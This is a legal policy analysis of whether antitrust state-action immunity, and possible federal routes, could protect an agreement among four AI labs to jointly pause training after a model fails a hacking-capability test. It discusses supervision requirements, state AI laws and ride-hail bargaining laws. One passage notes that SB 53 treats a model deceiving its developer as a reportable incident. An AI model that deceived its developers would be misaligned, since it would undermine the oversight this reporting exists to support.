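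A state's permission does not have to mention competition. In *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), a Wisconsin city had the only sewage treatment plant available to neighbouring towns. It refused to treat their sewage unless residents voted to join the city and use its sewers too. Wisconsin's statutes let cities run sewage systems and decide which areas to serve. The towns objected that no statute expressly allowed anticompetitive conduct, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought it unrealistic to expect a legislature to list every effect of a law. The Court found it enough that anticompetitive conduct was a foreseeable result of the power to refuse service.

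A general grant of power is not enough, however. In *Community Communications v. Boulder* (1982), a Colorado city tried to justify its restrictions on cable television by citing the state constitution, which gave cities broad authority over local affairs. As *Hallie* explains, that provision was neutral because Colorado had left the choice between competition and regulation to Boulder instead of making it itself.

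The Court gave a stricter-sounding version of the test in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013). Displacing competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the authority the legislature delegated, and the legislature must have foreseen and implicitly endorsed the effects. The Court also repeated that it disfavours state-action immunity. Both passages appear in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), its decision on teeth whitening.

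A statute that told a state AI office to "promote the safe development of AI" would probably fail this test, because the office could do that in many ways without restricting competition. A statute that let developers agree to suspend training after a failed safety test would almost certainly pass. The outcome is harder to predict for a law that let labs "coordinate their response to safety incidents". Sharing warnings is an ordinary result of such a law, but a joint 90-day pause may not be. Labs that want to pause together should ask the legislature to mention pauses explicitly in the statute.

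The state's permission also covers only the conduct it was given for. *Ticor* gives the example of Michigan, which can regulate its electric utilities without approving a monopoly in light bulbs. If a state permitted safety pauses and the labs used one to agree on subscription prices, the price agreement would have no protection.

A clear statute might permit pauses without saying which test should trigger them or how long they should last. If the labs fill these gaps themselves, they may choose whatever suits them best. According to *Ticor*, a clear policy shows little more than that the state did not act by accident. It does not show that anyone in government approved what the firms did.

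### The surgeon in Astoria

Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, an Oregon town of about 10,000 people with one hospital. He declined a partnership in the local clinic and set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent him almost no patients and referred some to surgeons as far as 50 miles away. Clinic doctors later started and took part in a hospital review of his work, and the hospital's committee recommended ending his right to practise there. He resigned before the review was over.

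Patrick sued under the Sherman Act. The judge told jurors they could find for him only if the doctors had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. The jury awarded him $650,000, which the court trebled. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict. It agreed there was substantial evidence of bad faith, but held that Oregon's involvement in peer review made the doctors immune.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). Active supervision requires that state officials "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts", and that they disapprove the ones that do not fit state policy. Nobody in Oregon had been doing this:

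- The state's Health Division could make sure that hospitals had a review procedure, but it could not overturn a hospital's decision about a doctor.
- The Board of Medical Examiners received notice when a hospital ended a doctor's privileges. It could then consider action against the doctor's licence, but it had no power to reverse the hospital.
- Oregon's courts might not hear such cases at all. If they did, they would check only that the procedure was reasonable and that there was some evidence of a threat to patients.

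AI oversight could easily have the same weakness. An office that certified the labs' testing procedures would resemble the Health Division, and one that received notice of each pause would resemble the Board of Medical Examiners. Neither would protect the labs from a lawsuit, though both might be useful to the public.

The 8–0 decision reinstated a $2.2 million award against the doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peer Review Teams That Censure Doctors Can Be Sued for Damages*.

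They had warned the Court that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage doctors from reviewing each other's work and so harm patients. The labs now make a similar argument about safety. The Court replied that the argument about peer review was one for Congress. A federal statute, the Health Care Quality Improvement Act, does protect properly conducted peer review whether or not a state supervises it, as Law and the Physician (1993) points out.

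### Silence is not approval

Title insurance protects property owners against losses from defects in their legal title, such as a forged deed or a missing heir. In several states, insurers organised private rating bureaus that set uniform fees for title searches and filed them with the state's insurance office. Under what *Ticor* calls a "negative option" system, the fees took effect unless officials rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days.

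Officials had the power to reject rates, so the system looked better than Oregon's, but the Court examined how they had used that power. Wisconsin approved a rate increase in 1971, although the bureau did not supply the justification the state had requested until 1978. When the bureau asked for a further 11% in 1981, officials checked its figures for accuracy but did not examine the insurers' expenses. An official testified that real scrutiny would have been impossible without examining those expenses. In Montana, officials let new rates take effect immediately on the understanding that profit data would follow, and there was no evidence that the data ever arrived.

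The Court rejected the insurers' argument that these states' inaction legally counted as approval. It held that "the mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. It also rejected the appeals court's more generous test, under which a state programme generally qualified if it had staff, money, legal powers and some basic level of activity. The insurers had to show that officials had taken the necessary steps to determine the details of the rates.

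By contrast, the states in *Southern Motor Carriers* regularly held hearings on the truckers' proposed rates, even though those rates could also take effect if officials did nothing. The federal government conceded that this was active supervision.

*Ticor* gives regulated firms a reason to want a demanding regulator. The insurers lost their immunity in Wisconsin and Montana because state officials had not adequately reviewed their filings. If a state AI office approved the four-lab pause after only glancing at the paperwork, the labs would also lack immunity. They would find out only when somebody sued, perhaps years after the pause, and they, not the state, would owe any treble damages.

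Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states told the Court that they did not want broad immunity. If any state involvement in an industry were enough to override antitrust law, a state could not regulate it lightly without losing the benefits of competition. For AI, this means a state can require labs to report safety incidents without giving antitrust immunity to every agreement they make.

In *Ticor*, the Court did not question systems in which officials check a sample of prices or set a rate of return, or in which supervision occasionally lapses. It also stressed that the case was about price-fixing, which it considers the worst antitrust offence. The labs could therefore argue that officials may supervise a safety pause less closely than prices. Relying on that argument would be risky, because courts ordinarily put limits on output in the same category as price-fixing.

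### Who needs a supervisor, and who can be one

The Wisconsin towns in *Hallie* also complained that the state had not actively supervised Eau Claire, but the Court held that cities do not need such supervision. A city is an arm of the state, and there is little danger that it is secretly fixing prices for private gain. It also faces voters and public scrutiny. A private party presumably acts mainly for its own benefit, so the exception would not cover an agreement among labs. The labs also could not use a city as their supervisor, because a federal appeals court held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Seattle* (2018) that the state itself must do the supervising.

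The question is harder when a state makes an industry's own members into officials. North Carolina's dental board was legally a state agency, but six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's dentists. By 2003, non-dentists had begun to offer teeth whitening at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board then sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the non-dentists left the market.

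North Carolina's statute did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed, but it relied on the letters. The FTC brought a case and rejected the board's argument that it was protecting the public, citing evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

The board in *Dental Examiners* argued that a state agency does not need supervision, and did not claim to have had any. The Supreme Court held that an agency does need supervision, whatever its official title, if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active participants in the market it regulates. The Court said that it was not questioning the board members' good faith, because people can confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing. This could easily happen in AI too, where a lab's researchers may sincerely believe that every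 developer should use the safety tests their own lab is best at passing.

The Court then listed the few requirements that apply to active supervision in every case. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, not merely the procedure behind it, and must have the power to veto or modify it. The supervisor must actually make a decision of its own, not just have the potential to make one. It also may not be an active market participant. Everything else depends on the circumstances, and the supervisor does not have to be involved day to day or manage every detail.

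Justice Alito, joined by two other justices, dissented, arguing that a state agency is part of the state and that this should have settled the matter. He pointed out that the growers in *Parker* had decisive power over the raisin programme, which plainly existed to benefit them. That description is fair, but the growers could only block a programme and could not adopt one without the commission. This suggests that the labs could safely keep the right to refuse a pause as long as they could not impose one without the state's approval.

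Alito's practical objection is more troubling for AI. States put dentists on dental boards because dentists understand dentistry, and people outside the profession would be less biased but also less competent. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If a state excluded them all, its supervisor might not understand the test results. The majority answered that a state may use industry experts as regulators if somebody outside the industry supervises them, but that supervisor needs to know enough to disagree with the experts.

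Alito also complained that the majority had not explained what a "controlling number" is, or whether a dentist who stops practising during a short term on the board is still a market participant. FTC staff (2015) addressed both questions in guidance for state officials, published eight months after the decision. The guidance concerns licensing boards and does not bind the Commission, but it is much more specific than the Court's opinion.

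The staff treated anyone who temporarily leaves an occupation to serve on the board regulating it as an active participant. They also wrote that active participants can be a controlling number even when they are a minority of the board. In one example, an electricians' board has four outside members and three electricians, but needs five votes to adopt a rule. The electricians can block any rule, so the board needs active supervision. A board may also need supervision if the outsiders have enough votes to adopt rules but routinely defer to the electricians.

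### A checklist

Taken together, the cases and the FTC guidance suggest six questions about any private agreement that relies on state-action immunity:

1. Has the legislature permitted this kind of restraint, or given a power whose ordinary result is such a restraint?
2. Is the supervisor a state official who does not take part in the market?
3. Can the supervisor veto the agreement or change its terms?
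4. Did the supervisor have enough evidence to judge the substance of the agreement?
5. Did the supervisor actually make a decision before the restraint took effect?
6. Did the supervisor explain the decision in writing?

The Court's list of constant requirements includes neither a written decision nor prior review. Both come from the staff guidance, which treats prior review as a principle and a written decision as one factor among several. Still, omitting either would be unwise. A written decision shows that the review happened and makes clear who is politically responsible for the result.

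The guidance lets the supervisor rely on a suitable hearing or on data the board has already collected. But the supervisor must still judge the merits independently, and may need to commission studies, hear from affected customers or check figures. In *Ticor*, a Connecticut official testified that he had carefully reviewed a 20% increase but had no authority to question certain expenses he considered quite high. The Court sent the Connecticut part of the case back to the appeals court without deciding it. An official supervising AI labs who could read the summary of a test but could not demand the logs behind it would have much the same problem as the Connecticut official.

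### The four-lab pause under a state official

Suppose a state legislature has expressly permitted safety pauses and created an AI office to supervise them. The four labs file their agreement, whose test is whether a model can break into a defended network without human help. The office would have to make several decisions, each needing its own evidence.

| Decision | What the official has to judge | Evidence for the record |
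|---|---|---|
| Approving the agreement | Whether the test, the compute threshold and the 90-day length serve the state's policy | How often the test gives false alarms, what a delay costs customers, objections from smaller developers |
| Confirming a failure | Whether the model really broke in without human help | Full logs of the test, and a repeat of it if there is time |
| Stopping the other labs | Whether their models are similar enough to pose the same danger | Each lab's own results, which the office keeps from its rivals |
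| Keeping the pause in force | Whether the investigation still needs the full 90 days | Progress reports from the lab that failed |
| Restarting early or extending | Whether the danger has passed | New tests of the repaired model |

The official must be free to disagree with the labs on any of these. If the evidence shows that an investigation normally takes a month, the official should be able to approve 30 days of a proposed 90-day pause and refuse the rest. An official who could only approve or reject the agreement as written would still have a veto, which is legally enough. But that official would be under pressure to accept 90 days when the alternative was no pause.

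AI developers face a timing problem that the dentists and insurers did not. A new fee for title searches can wait for a hearing, but a pause in training is supposed to begin soon after the test fails. If the office needs two months to decide whether to stop training, the dangerous run may be over by then.

The office can do most of its review in advance. It could hold its hearing in January, change the terms if necessary, and issue a written decision in February. When the first lab's model fails on 1 March, the office only has to settle the facts of that failure. The failing lab can stop immediately without anyone's permission, because it is acting alone. An official then has, say, 48 hours to confirm the result and decide whether the other three must stop as well. Those labs would train for up to two more days, which is a drawback, but the alternative is to start a joint restraint that no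 official has yet reviewed.

The labs could argue that the February approval is enough by itself and that the pause can start automatically, because *Ticor* did not question systems in which officials set a rate of return and let firms work within it. This argument is reasonable if the trigger is as mechanical as a thermometer reading. It is weaker if somebody has to judge whether an engineer's hint counted as human help, because a private party would then be deciding whether three companies must stop. Relying on the 48-hour decision is safer than letting the pause start automatically.

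If the pause expires on 30 May as the office ordered, the labs need no further approval, because they go back to competing. To extend it, they need a new decision from the office before that date. They also need one if they jointly decide to restart early on new conditions, such as smaller training runs for another month, because that would be a new restraint.

### Why the labs and their evaluator cannot supervise

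A panel of senior safety researchers, one from each of the four labs, could not provide active supervision because all four would be active market participants, even though it would be the simplest way to get expert supervision. Making the panel a state agency would not change this. Neither would having the governor appoint its members, since the FTC guidance disregards how board members are chosen. Researchers who took a year's leave and planned to return would still count as active market participants. Adding a public official as a fifth member would not be enough either, because the researchers could outvote the official, and the guidance specifically says that such an arrangement is not active supervision.

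A state could instead hire researchers who have left the labs for good. If they still own shares in their old companies, a plaintiff would ask about it. Under the guidance, a state can generally avoid the conflict by using only people with no financial interest in the occupation they regulate. It would be sensible to apply the same rule to the AI office and require new officials to sell their shares before they start.

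An independent evaluator looks like a better candidate, particularly if it sells no models and has no stake in who wins, but it is still a private organisation, so its decision to stop training would not be a decision by the state. Active supervision is meant to ensure that a government accepts political responsibility for the restraint. Subscribers who are angry about a pause can vote against the governor whose AI office approved it, but not against a testing company. An evaluator that the labs pay also has a reason to keep them happy.

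The evaluator can still do most of the technical work, such as running the tests and inspecting the data centres. It can also recommend a pause, just as the dental board could have recommended a rule on teeth whitening. A state official then has to examine the recommendation and be willing to reject it. If the official's office approved 20 recommendations in a row, each within an hour and without asking a question, a plaintiff would cite *Ticor* to argue that the state had not actively supervised the evaluator.

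### A foolish policy can still be immune

*Ticor* says that the test for active supervision is "whether the anticompetitive scheme is the State's own", not whether the state's regulation is efficient. A court applying this test therefore does not ask whether the pause is a good idea. California was free to make raisins more expensive, and a state would be equally free to approve a pause that delayed better models for three months without making anyone safer.

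The labs would gain a lot from state supervision. Under *Professional Engineers*, they may be unable to defend a pause in court by arguing that competition is dangerous. A state official could accept that argument, and a federal court would not reconsider it. The official could also consider benefits to people who have never used an AI model, which a court might have to ignore under the rule of reason.

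The labs' motives would matter less too. In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a would-be competitor claimed that a city had conspired with an established billboard company to keep it out of the market. The Court refused to create a conspiracy exception to immunity because it did not want judges to investigate why officials had made a decision. *Dental Examiners* explains that the lack of such an exception makes it all the more important that the conditions for immunity are met. If one of the four labs supported the pause mainly because its next model was late, it would probably keep its immunity as long as the state had properly authorised and supervised the pause.

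Good motives cannot make up for missing supervision. Four labs that stopped for good reasons, on the advice of an expert evaluator, would still have no state-action immunity if the responsible official had never reviewed the file.

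## Could California or another state protect a pause among AI labs?

California, New York and Illinois are the three states with laws on frontier AI, but no official in any of them has the job of reviewing an agreement between labs. The laws concern how each developer manages its own risks. A state could pass a new law to protect a pause, and California recently passed a similar one for ride-hail drivers. It is less clear that one state should decide, or would be allowed to decide, for the whole country how fast AI develops.

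### What the three AI laws leave out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the only one of the three already in force. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

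SB 53 contains nothing about agreements between developers. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, but it cannot order a lab to stop training, and it cannot approve or veto a joint decision to stop. A court looking for a policy of displacing competition would find nearly the opposite, because the legislature declared that transparency can advance competition and provided that SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "a very light-touch approach".

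Each large developer must describe how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". This is the most useful wording for the labs, which could argue that the legislature expected them to talk to each other. But an industry can agree on how to test a model without agreeing to stop training, so a pause is not an ordinary result of that provision.

SB 53 could even lead California to repeat the mistake of its old wine law, under which it punished merchants for undercutting Gallo's prices. Suppose each of the four labs writes into its framework that it will stop training for 90 days whenever another lab's model fails the test. Since a large developer must comply with its own framework, the attorney general could fine a lab that kept training. California would then be enforcing a restraint that the labs had chosen and no official had reviewed, so the labs would have no immunity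 even though state law bound them to the pause.

The state might not even hear about the failed test in time. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer, and that doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. A model that breaks into a practice network has harmed nobody, so its developer might not report the result until a quarterly summary.

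New York and Illinois have not filled these gaps. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the three states' laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires outside audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office is the closest any of the three states has come to creating a supervisor. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office's tasks are administering the act, enforcing some of its provisions, and approving federal reporting standards as alternatives. The office could presumably write detailed rules about reports, but a rule that let rivals jointly stop training would be hard to defend, because the legislature would not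 have chosen that policy.

The Illinois law also starts on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the audit duty a year later. The auditors will check whether each lab follows its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). That check does not assess whether the standards are good, and the auditors are not state officials.

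### What a pause statute would have to contain

A state that wanted to protect the four-lab pause would need a new statute. It would have to permit such pauses expressly and give a disinterested state office the power to review, change and veto them. It should also:

- say why the state prefers a joint pause to competition after a failed safety test
- leave prices, customers and all other business decisions to each lab alone
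- let the office demand test logs and training records, wherever the computers are
- forbid any joint restraint to start without the office's written approval
- set deadlines short enough for an emergency.

Two recent attempts to let ride-hail drivers bargain collectively show which of these provisions matter most. Labour law protects employees who bargain collectively, but Uber and Lyft drivers are generally independent contractors. Antitrust law treats contractors as separate businesses, so it may be price-fixing for them to jointly demand a higher rate per mile. A government that wants drivers to bargain together therefore faces much the same problem as one that wants the labs to pause.

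### Why Seattle failed

In 2015 Seattle passed an ordinance that let ride-hail drivers choose a representative to negotiate with the companies over pay and other terms. A city official had to approve any agreement. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Seattle* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ordinance did not qualify for state-action immunity because it failed both parts of the *Midcal* test.

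The city relied on Washington statutes that allowed it to regulate for-hire transport. These covered the service that passengers receive, such as its safety and fares, but not what drivers and ride-hail companies pay each other. The court did not think that price-fixing over those payments was a foreseeable result of the statutes. The legislature had also declared that cities could regulate for-hire transport without antitrust liability. The court held that this declaration was not enough, because a state must adopt a policy of replacing competition and cannot simply announce an exemption from federal law.

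The second problem was that the state of Washington took no part in supervising the payments. State supervision was required because private parties would negotiate the payments, and the city's own review could not replace it.

Fourteen states supported Seattle's request for a rehearing, arguing in *US Chamber of Commerce v Seattle amicus brief 14 states* that the court demanded too much detail in state statutes and too much state involvement in what cities do. They took no position on whether the ordinance was wise. The decision stood, and it binds the federal court in California that is hearing *Buist v. Anthropic*.

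A legislature could easily repeat Washington's first mistake with AI by giving an office broad power over the safety of frontier models and declaring developers who cooperate with it immune from antitrust law. That declaration would not substitute for a decision by the legislature to prefer joint pauses to competition.

### California's second attempt

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025), which covers ride-hail drivers, is much more careful. It declares that the economic benefit of negotiated agreements outweighs their anticompetitive effect, and that the state intends the state-action exemption to apply. But it also sets out in detail who may bargain, about what, and how the state will check the result.

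An elected or otherwise certified drivers' organisation negotiates with all the large ride-hail companies together. The companies may form a joint committee, so Uber and Lyft can coordinate on the terms they offer drivers. If the talks fail, the dispute can go to a mediator and then to an arbitrator. The resulting agreement goes to the Public Employment Relations Board, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as a quasi-judicial state agency.

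The board's general counsel must decide, among other things, whether the agreement serves the purposes of the law and whether it would harm competition more than the legislature contemplated. The counsel can demand further evidence and must give written reasons. The board then issues a final order approving or rejecting the agreement. The agreement binds nobody until the board approves it, and amendments also need approval. AB 1340 also leaves each company in sole control of its pricing, its software and where it operates.

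Aaron Gott, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* (2025) that federal law overrides AB 1340. He says California has authorised competitors to fix prices and then declared their agreement immune, which no state can do. A state law is invalid if it authorises conduct that necessarily violates the antitrust laws. Gott compares AB 1340 to liquor-pricing laws that courts struck down because private sellers set the prices and the state gave them legal force. He thinks the board changes little because its role is "administrative, not substantive".

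That description does not fit the text of AB 1340. The general counsel has to judge an agreement's purpose and its effect on competition, which is a review of substance, and the board can veto the agreement. The comparison with liquor pricing is also incomplete. In *324 Liquor v. Duffy* (1987), one of the cases Gott cites, the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum retail prices after finding that the state did not actively supervise them. If California actively supervises its agreements, they are immune, so the state has not authorised a violation. Gott accepts that state-action immunity, where it applies, is a defence to preemption.

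A better argument against AB 1340 is that the general counsel does not have to decide expressly whether the agreed pay is reasonable. In *Midcal*, the Court criticised California for not reviewing the reasonableness of wine prices. Asking whether the effects exceed those "contemplated by this act" is a weak test if nobody knows how large an effect the legislature had in mind. A two-sentence answer from the general counsel would give a plaintiff a good case, but the agreement would probably have solid protection if the general counsel compared the agreed rates with drivers' costs and passenger fares and assessed the likely effect on smaller companies.

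AB 1340 therefore looks valid as written, but nobody will know whether the supervision is adequate until the board reviews a real agreement, and it has not yet had one to review. The board recognised the drivers' union on 9 September 2026, and later that month the union still planned to survey drivers before bargaining (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). Massachusetts drivers had organised under a similar law in May, when no court had tested such laws (MacDonald and Ring, 2026, *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization*).

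The companies that can best afford a lawsuit may not bring one. Uber and Lyft agreed to back AB 1340 in a deal that also lowered their insurance costs (Bloomberg Law, *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill*, 2025), but a passenger or a smaller company could still sue. AI labs would likewise support their own pause, so the challenge would come from subscribers or from a developer outside the agreement.

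### What to copy from AB 1340, and what to change

An AI statute could copy most of the board's review but should not copy its timetable. The general counsel normally has 60 days to make a recommendation, and the board has another 21 to decide. If the first lab's model failed on 1 March and the review began that day, the board could take until 21 May, nine days before the 90-day pause was due to end. An AI office could use such a timetable to approve the agreement in advance, but it would need a faster one to confirm that a model had failed.

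AB 1340 has a faster procedure for emergencies. If a court blocks part of an agreement for one company, the parties renegotiate that part, and the board must rule on the new version within 14 days. This shows that California is willing to set shorter deadlines, but 14 days is still too long to let a possibly dangerous training run continue.

AB 1340's voting rule is also a poor fit for AI labs. Companies that together provide at least 80% of rides, including the two largest, can accept an agreement that binds every other large company. Under the same rule, the leading AI labs could stop a smaller rival just as it was catching up. Binding only the labs that signed would be safer, although a lab that stayed out could then keep developing its models during the pause. AB 1340 also requires an arbitrator to consider whether an agreement would discriminate against smaller companies or new entrants.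 An AI office should have to answer the same question about every pause it approves.

### Could a private body do the supervising?

Some AI bills would rely on private organisations instead of building up a state agency. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This approach is attractive because such a body could pay for experts and update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

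The protection in SB 813 concerns harm caused by a model, so a certificate would not protect a lab accused of conspiring with its rivals. A legislature could extend the protection to antitrust claims, but a certifying body would still make a poor supervisor. The attorney general would approve the body and could later withdraw its designation, but would be judging its general fitness, as the Oregon Health Division did when it checked hospital procedures in *Patrick v. Burget*, rather than reviewing any particular pause.

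Under *Dental Examiners*, a board of public officials and industry experts would need a supervisor if lab employees could control or block its decisions. A board of academics, security experts and consumer representatives would have fewer conflicts of interest, but a court could still treat it as private if the state merely designated it.

Under AB 1340, a private arbitrator hears evidence and recommends terms, and a state board then decides whether to approve them. The sensible arrangement is to give a private AI evaluator the same role, but the state would still need staff who could understand the evaluator's report.

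### Most of the people affected live elsewhere

A pause that California approved would slow AI for subscribers in every state. About one American in nine lives in California. If subscribers are spread the same way, people who cannot vote in California would bear about $107 million of subscribers' $120 million loss from a slowdown in the earlier illustration. The Supreme Court upheld the raisin programme in *Parker* despite a similar imbalance.

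Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a federal judge, objected to this result in *Antitrust and the Economics of Federalism* (1983). Residents who pay more because of their own state's policy can vote against it or move away, but neither check protects people in other states. Easterbrook would have let states restrain competition fairly freely only where their own residents bore the cost. In 2003 an FTC staff task force also recommended that courts recognise the problem of very large spillovers into other states.

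Courts have not made this a third condition for immunity, so the labs could rely on *Parker* for now. But a judge who disliked a California pause could cite the spillover as a reason to read the statute narrowly or demand closer supervision.

California's raisin growers kept the gains from higher prices, while people in other states paid. A pause that prevents a catastrophe, by contrast, would benefit people in other states too, though they would still have no say in whether the delay is worth it. California's officials might approve too many pauses because outsiders bear most of the burden, or too few because outsiders get most of the benefit. The state's own labs would be lobbying those officials throughout.

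If several states acted together, they would represent more of the people affected. But lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), so all three together would still leave most of the market unrepresented. The states would also need to avoid giving the labs three different orders about the same training run.

State-action immunity also protects against federal antitrust law only, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. California can exempt a pause from its own statute, as AB 1340 does for ride-hail agreements, but it cannot exempt the pause from New York's. A subscriber in New York or the state's attorney general could try to sue under New York law even if California had supervised the pause perfectly. The labs would need similar permission in each state where that risk was serious, or a federal law.

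### May one state regulate a national industry?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The labs could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has large effects elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so producers complained that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The law treated local and out-of-state producers alike, and it survived.

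A pause statute should therefore treat a lab from Texas the same as one from San Francisco. Even then it would not be entirely safe, because most of the justices in *Ross* left room to challenge an even-handed law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. The law in *Ross* also applied to pork sold in California, and a training run in a Texas data centre is further from the state's authority. The best answer is probably for California to bind only labs that consent. A lab that wanted immunity would have to accept the office's orders and inspections wherever it trained its models.

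The raisin growers too faced a Commerce Clause challenge, which the Court rejected in *Parker* partly because the federal government had supported the programme, including with loans. The labs would lack that advantage, because the current federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### What Washington could do to a state's pause

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Earlier in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

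The order did not stop New York from finalising its law in March 2026 or Illinois from passing one in July. That month, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had essentially created a national framework without federal action. Congress can still replace that framework.

Federal preemption would be worse for labs in a supervised pause than for labs under a state reporting duty, which would only be freed from filing reports. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier training during a pause, the state office might lose its power to veto the labs' agreement, and the labs would then lose their antitrust immunity. The agreement should therefore end automatically if the office loses its authority.

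Federal contracts could cause a similar problem. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a pause statute had the same exception, a lab under contract to deliver a new model to the Defense Department by April could keep training while its three rivals waited. The labs would have to decide in advance whether the others could then resume.

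### Does any state have the staff?

An official supervising the four-lab pause has to interpret a failed hacking test and compare the models of rival labs. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It receives reports under SB 53, but the law does not require it to hire anyone who could run such a test.

California could have the labs pay for the expertise. Under AB 1340, the drivers' organisation and the companies each pay half the cost of an arbitrator, and the board can divide the companies' half according to market share. An AI office could charge the labs in the same way and use the money to hire testers. The office should choose and instruct the testers itself, so that they do not depend on the labs for their next contract.

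Equipment is harder to provide. SB 53 also provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds the work, and the cluster would still have to be built. The labs would also be reluctant to copy an unreleased model onto a state computer, where hackers might steal it. The office's testers would probably have to work on the lab's own machines. Before the first model failed, they would need security clearance from the lab, some knowledge of its systems and practice running the test. If they started preparing on 1 March, they could not give the office an independent answer within 48 hours.

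## Can the federal government give supervised immunity under existing law?

A federal supervisor would avoid several of California's problems. It would answer to subscribers in every state, it would not be limited by the dormant Commerce Clause, and it could borrow staff from agencies that already know how to break into defended networks. But *Parker* does not apply to federal officials, so they can protect a joint pause only if an act of Congress lets them. Among existing statutes, only section 708 of the Defense Production Act is likely to fit the four-lab agreement, and the President would have to start the process.

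### Why a federal official cannot simply approve a pause

*Parker* rests on respect for the states as sovereigns. Federal officials do not act for a separate sovereign, and their job is to carry out the Sherman Act, which Congress wrote.

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Roosevelt administration prosecuted oil companies for propping up gasoline prices, although it had itself wanted to end gasoline price wars during the Depression. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the government could exempt an industry's plans from antitrust law by approving them. In 1935 the major oil companies in the Midwest began buying surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from lowering the market price. They never obtained approval for this programme, and they continued it after the act ended that June.

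The companies argued that federal officials had known about the buying and gone along with it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions anyway. It said Congress had laid down only one way to obtain immunity, so the companies would not have been immune even if officials had "winked at" the programme. Otherwise, the Court wrote, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy.

The federal government now encourages AI labs to take voluntary steps on frontier AI. In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. An executive order also asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty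 and AI Security Collaboration*, earlier reports suggested that officials had considered 90 days.

A lab can safely grant the 30 days on its own. But if four labs promise each other to grant 90 days, neither White House document would protect that agreement. The Justice Department would probably not sue over a delay the White House had wanted, but subscribers and state attorneys general could. The next administration could also sue, and it would have up to five years from the end of the conspiracy to bring criminal charges.

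The labs therefore have to look for a statute. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing avenues offer various degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That fairly describes the options for testing and warnings, but there are far fewer for a pause.

| Route | Who approves | What the labs would get | How closely the government watches | Could it cover the four-lab pause? |
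|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied immunity | Nobody; a court infers it from a regulator's powers | Dismissal of antitrust claims | Closely, if the regulator uses its powers | No, because AI has no such regulator |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A presidential delegate and the Attorney General | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Officials attend meetings, inspect records and can end the agreement | Possibly |
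| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody; the labs send a notice | Rule of reason and single damages | Hardly at all | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Nobody | An exemption for sharing cyber threat information | Hardly at all | No |

### Implied immunity: when a regulator is already in charge

Congress sometimes creates a regulator without mentioning antitrust law. If the regulator's rules are incompatible with antitrust law, a court may conclude that antitrust law does not apply.

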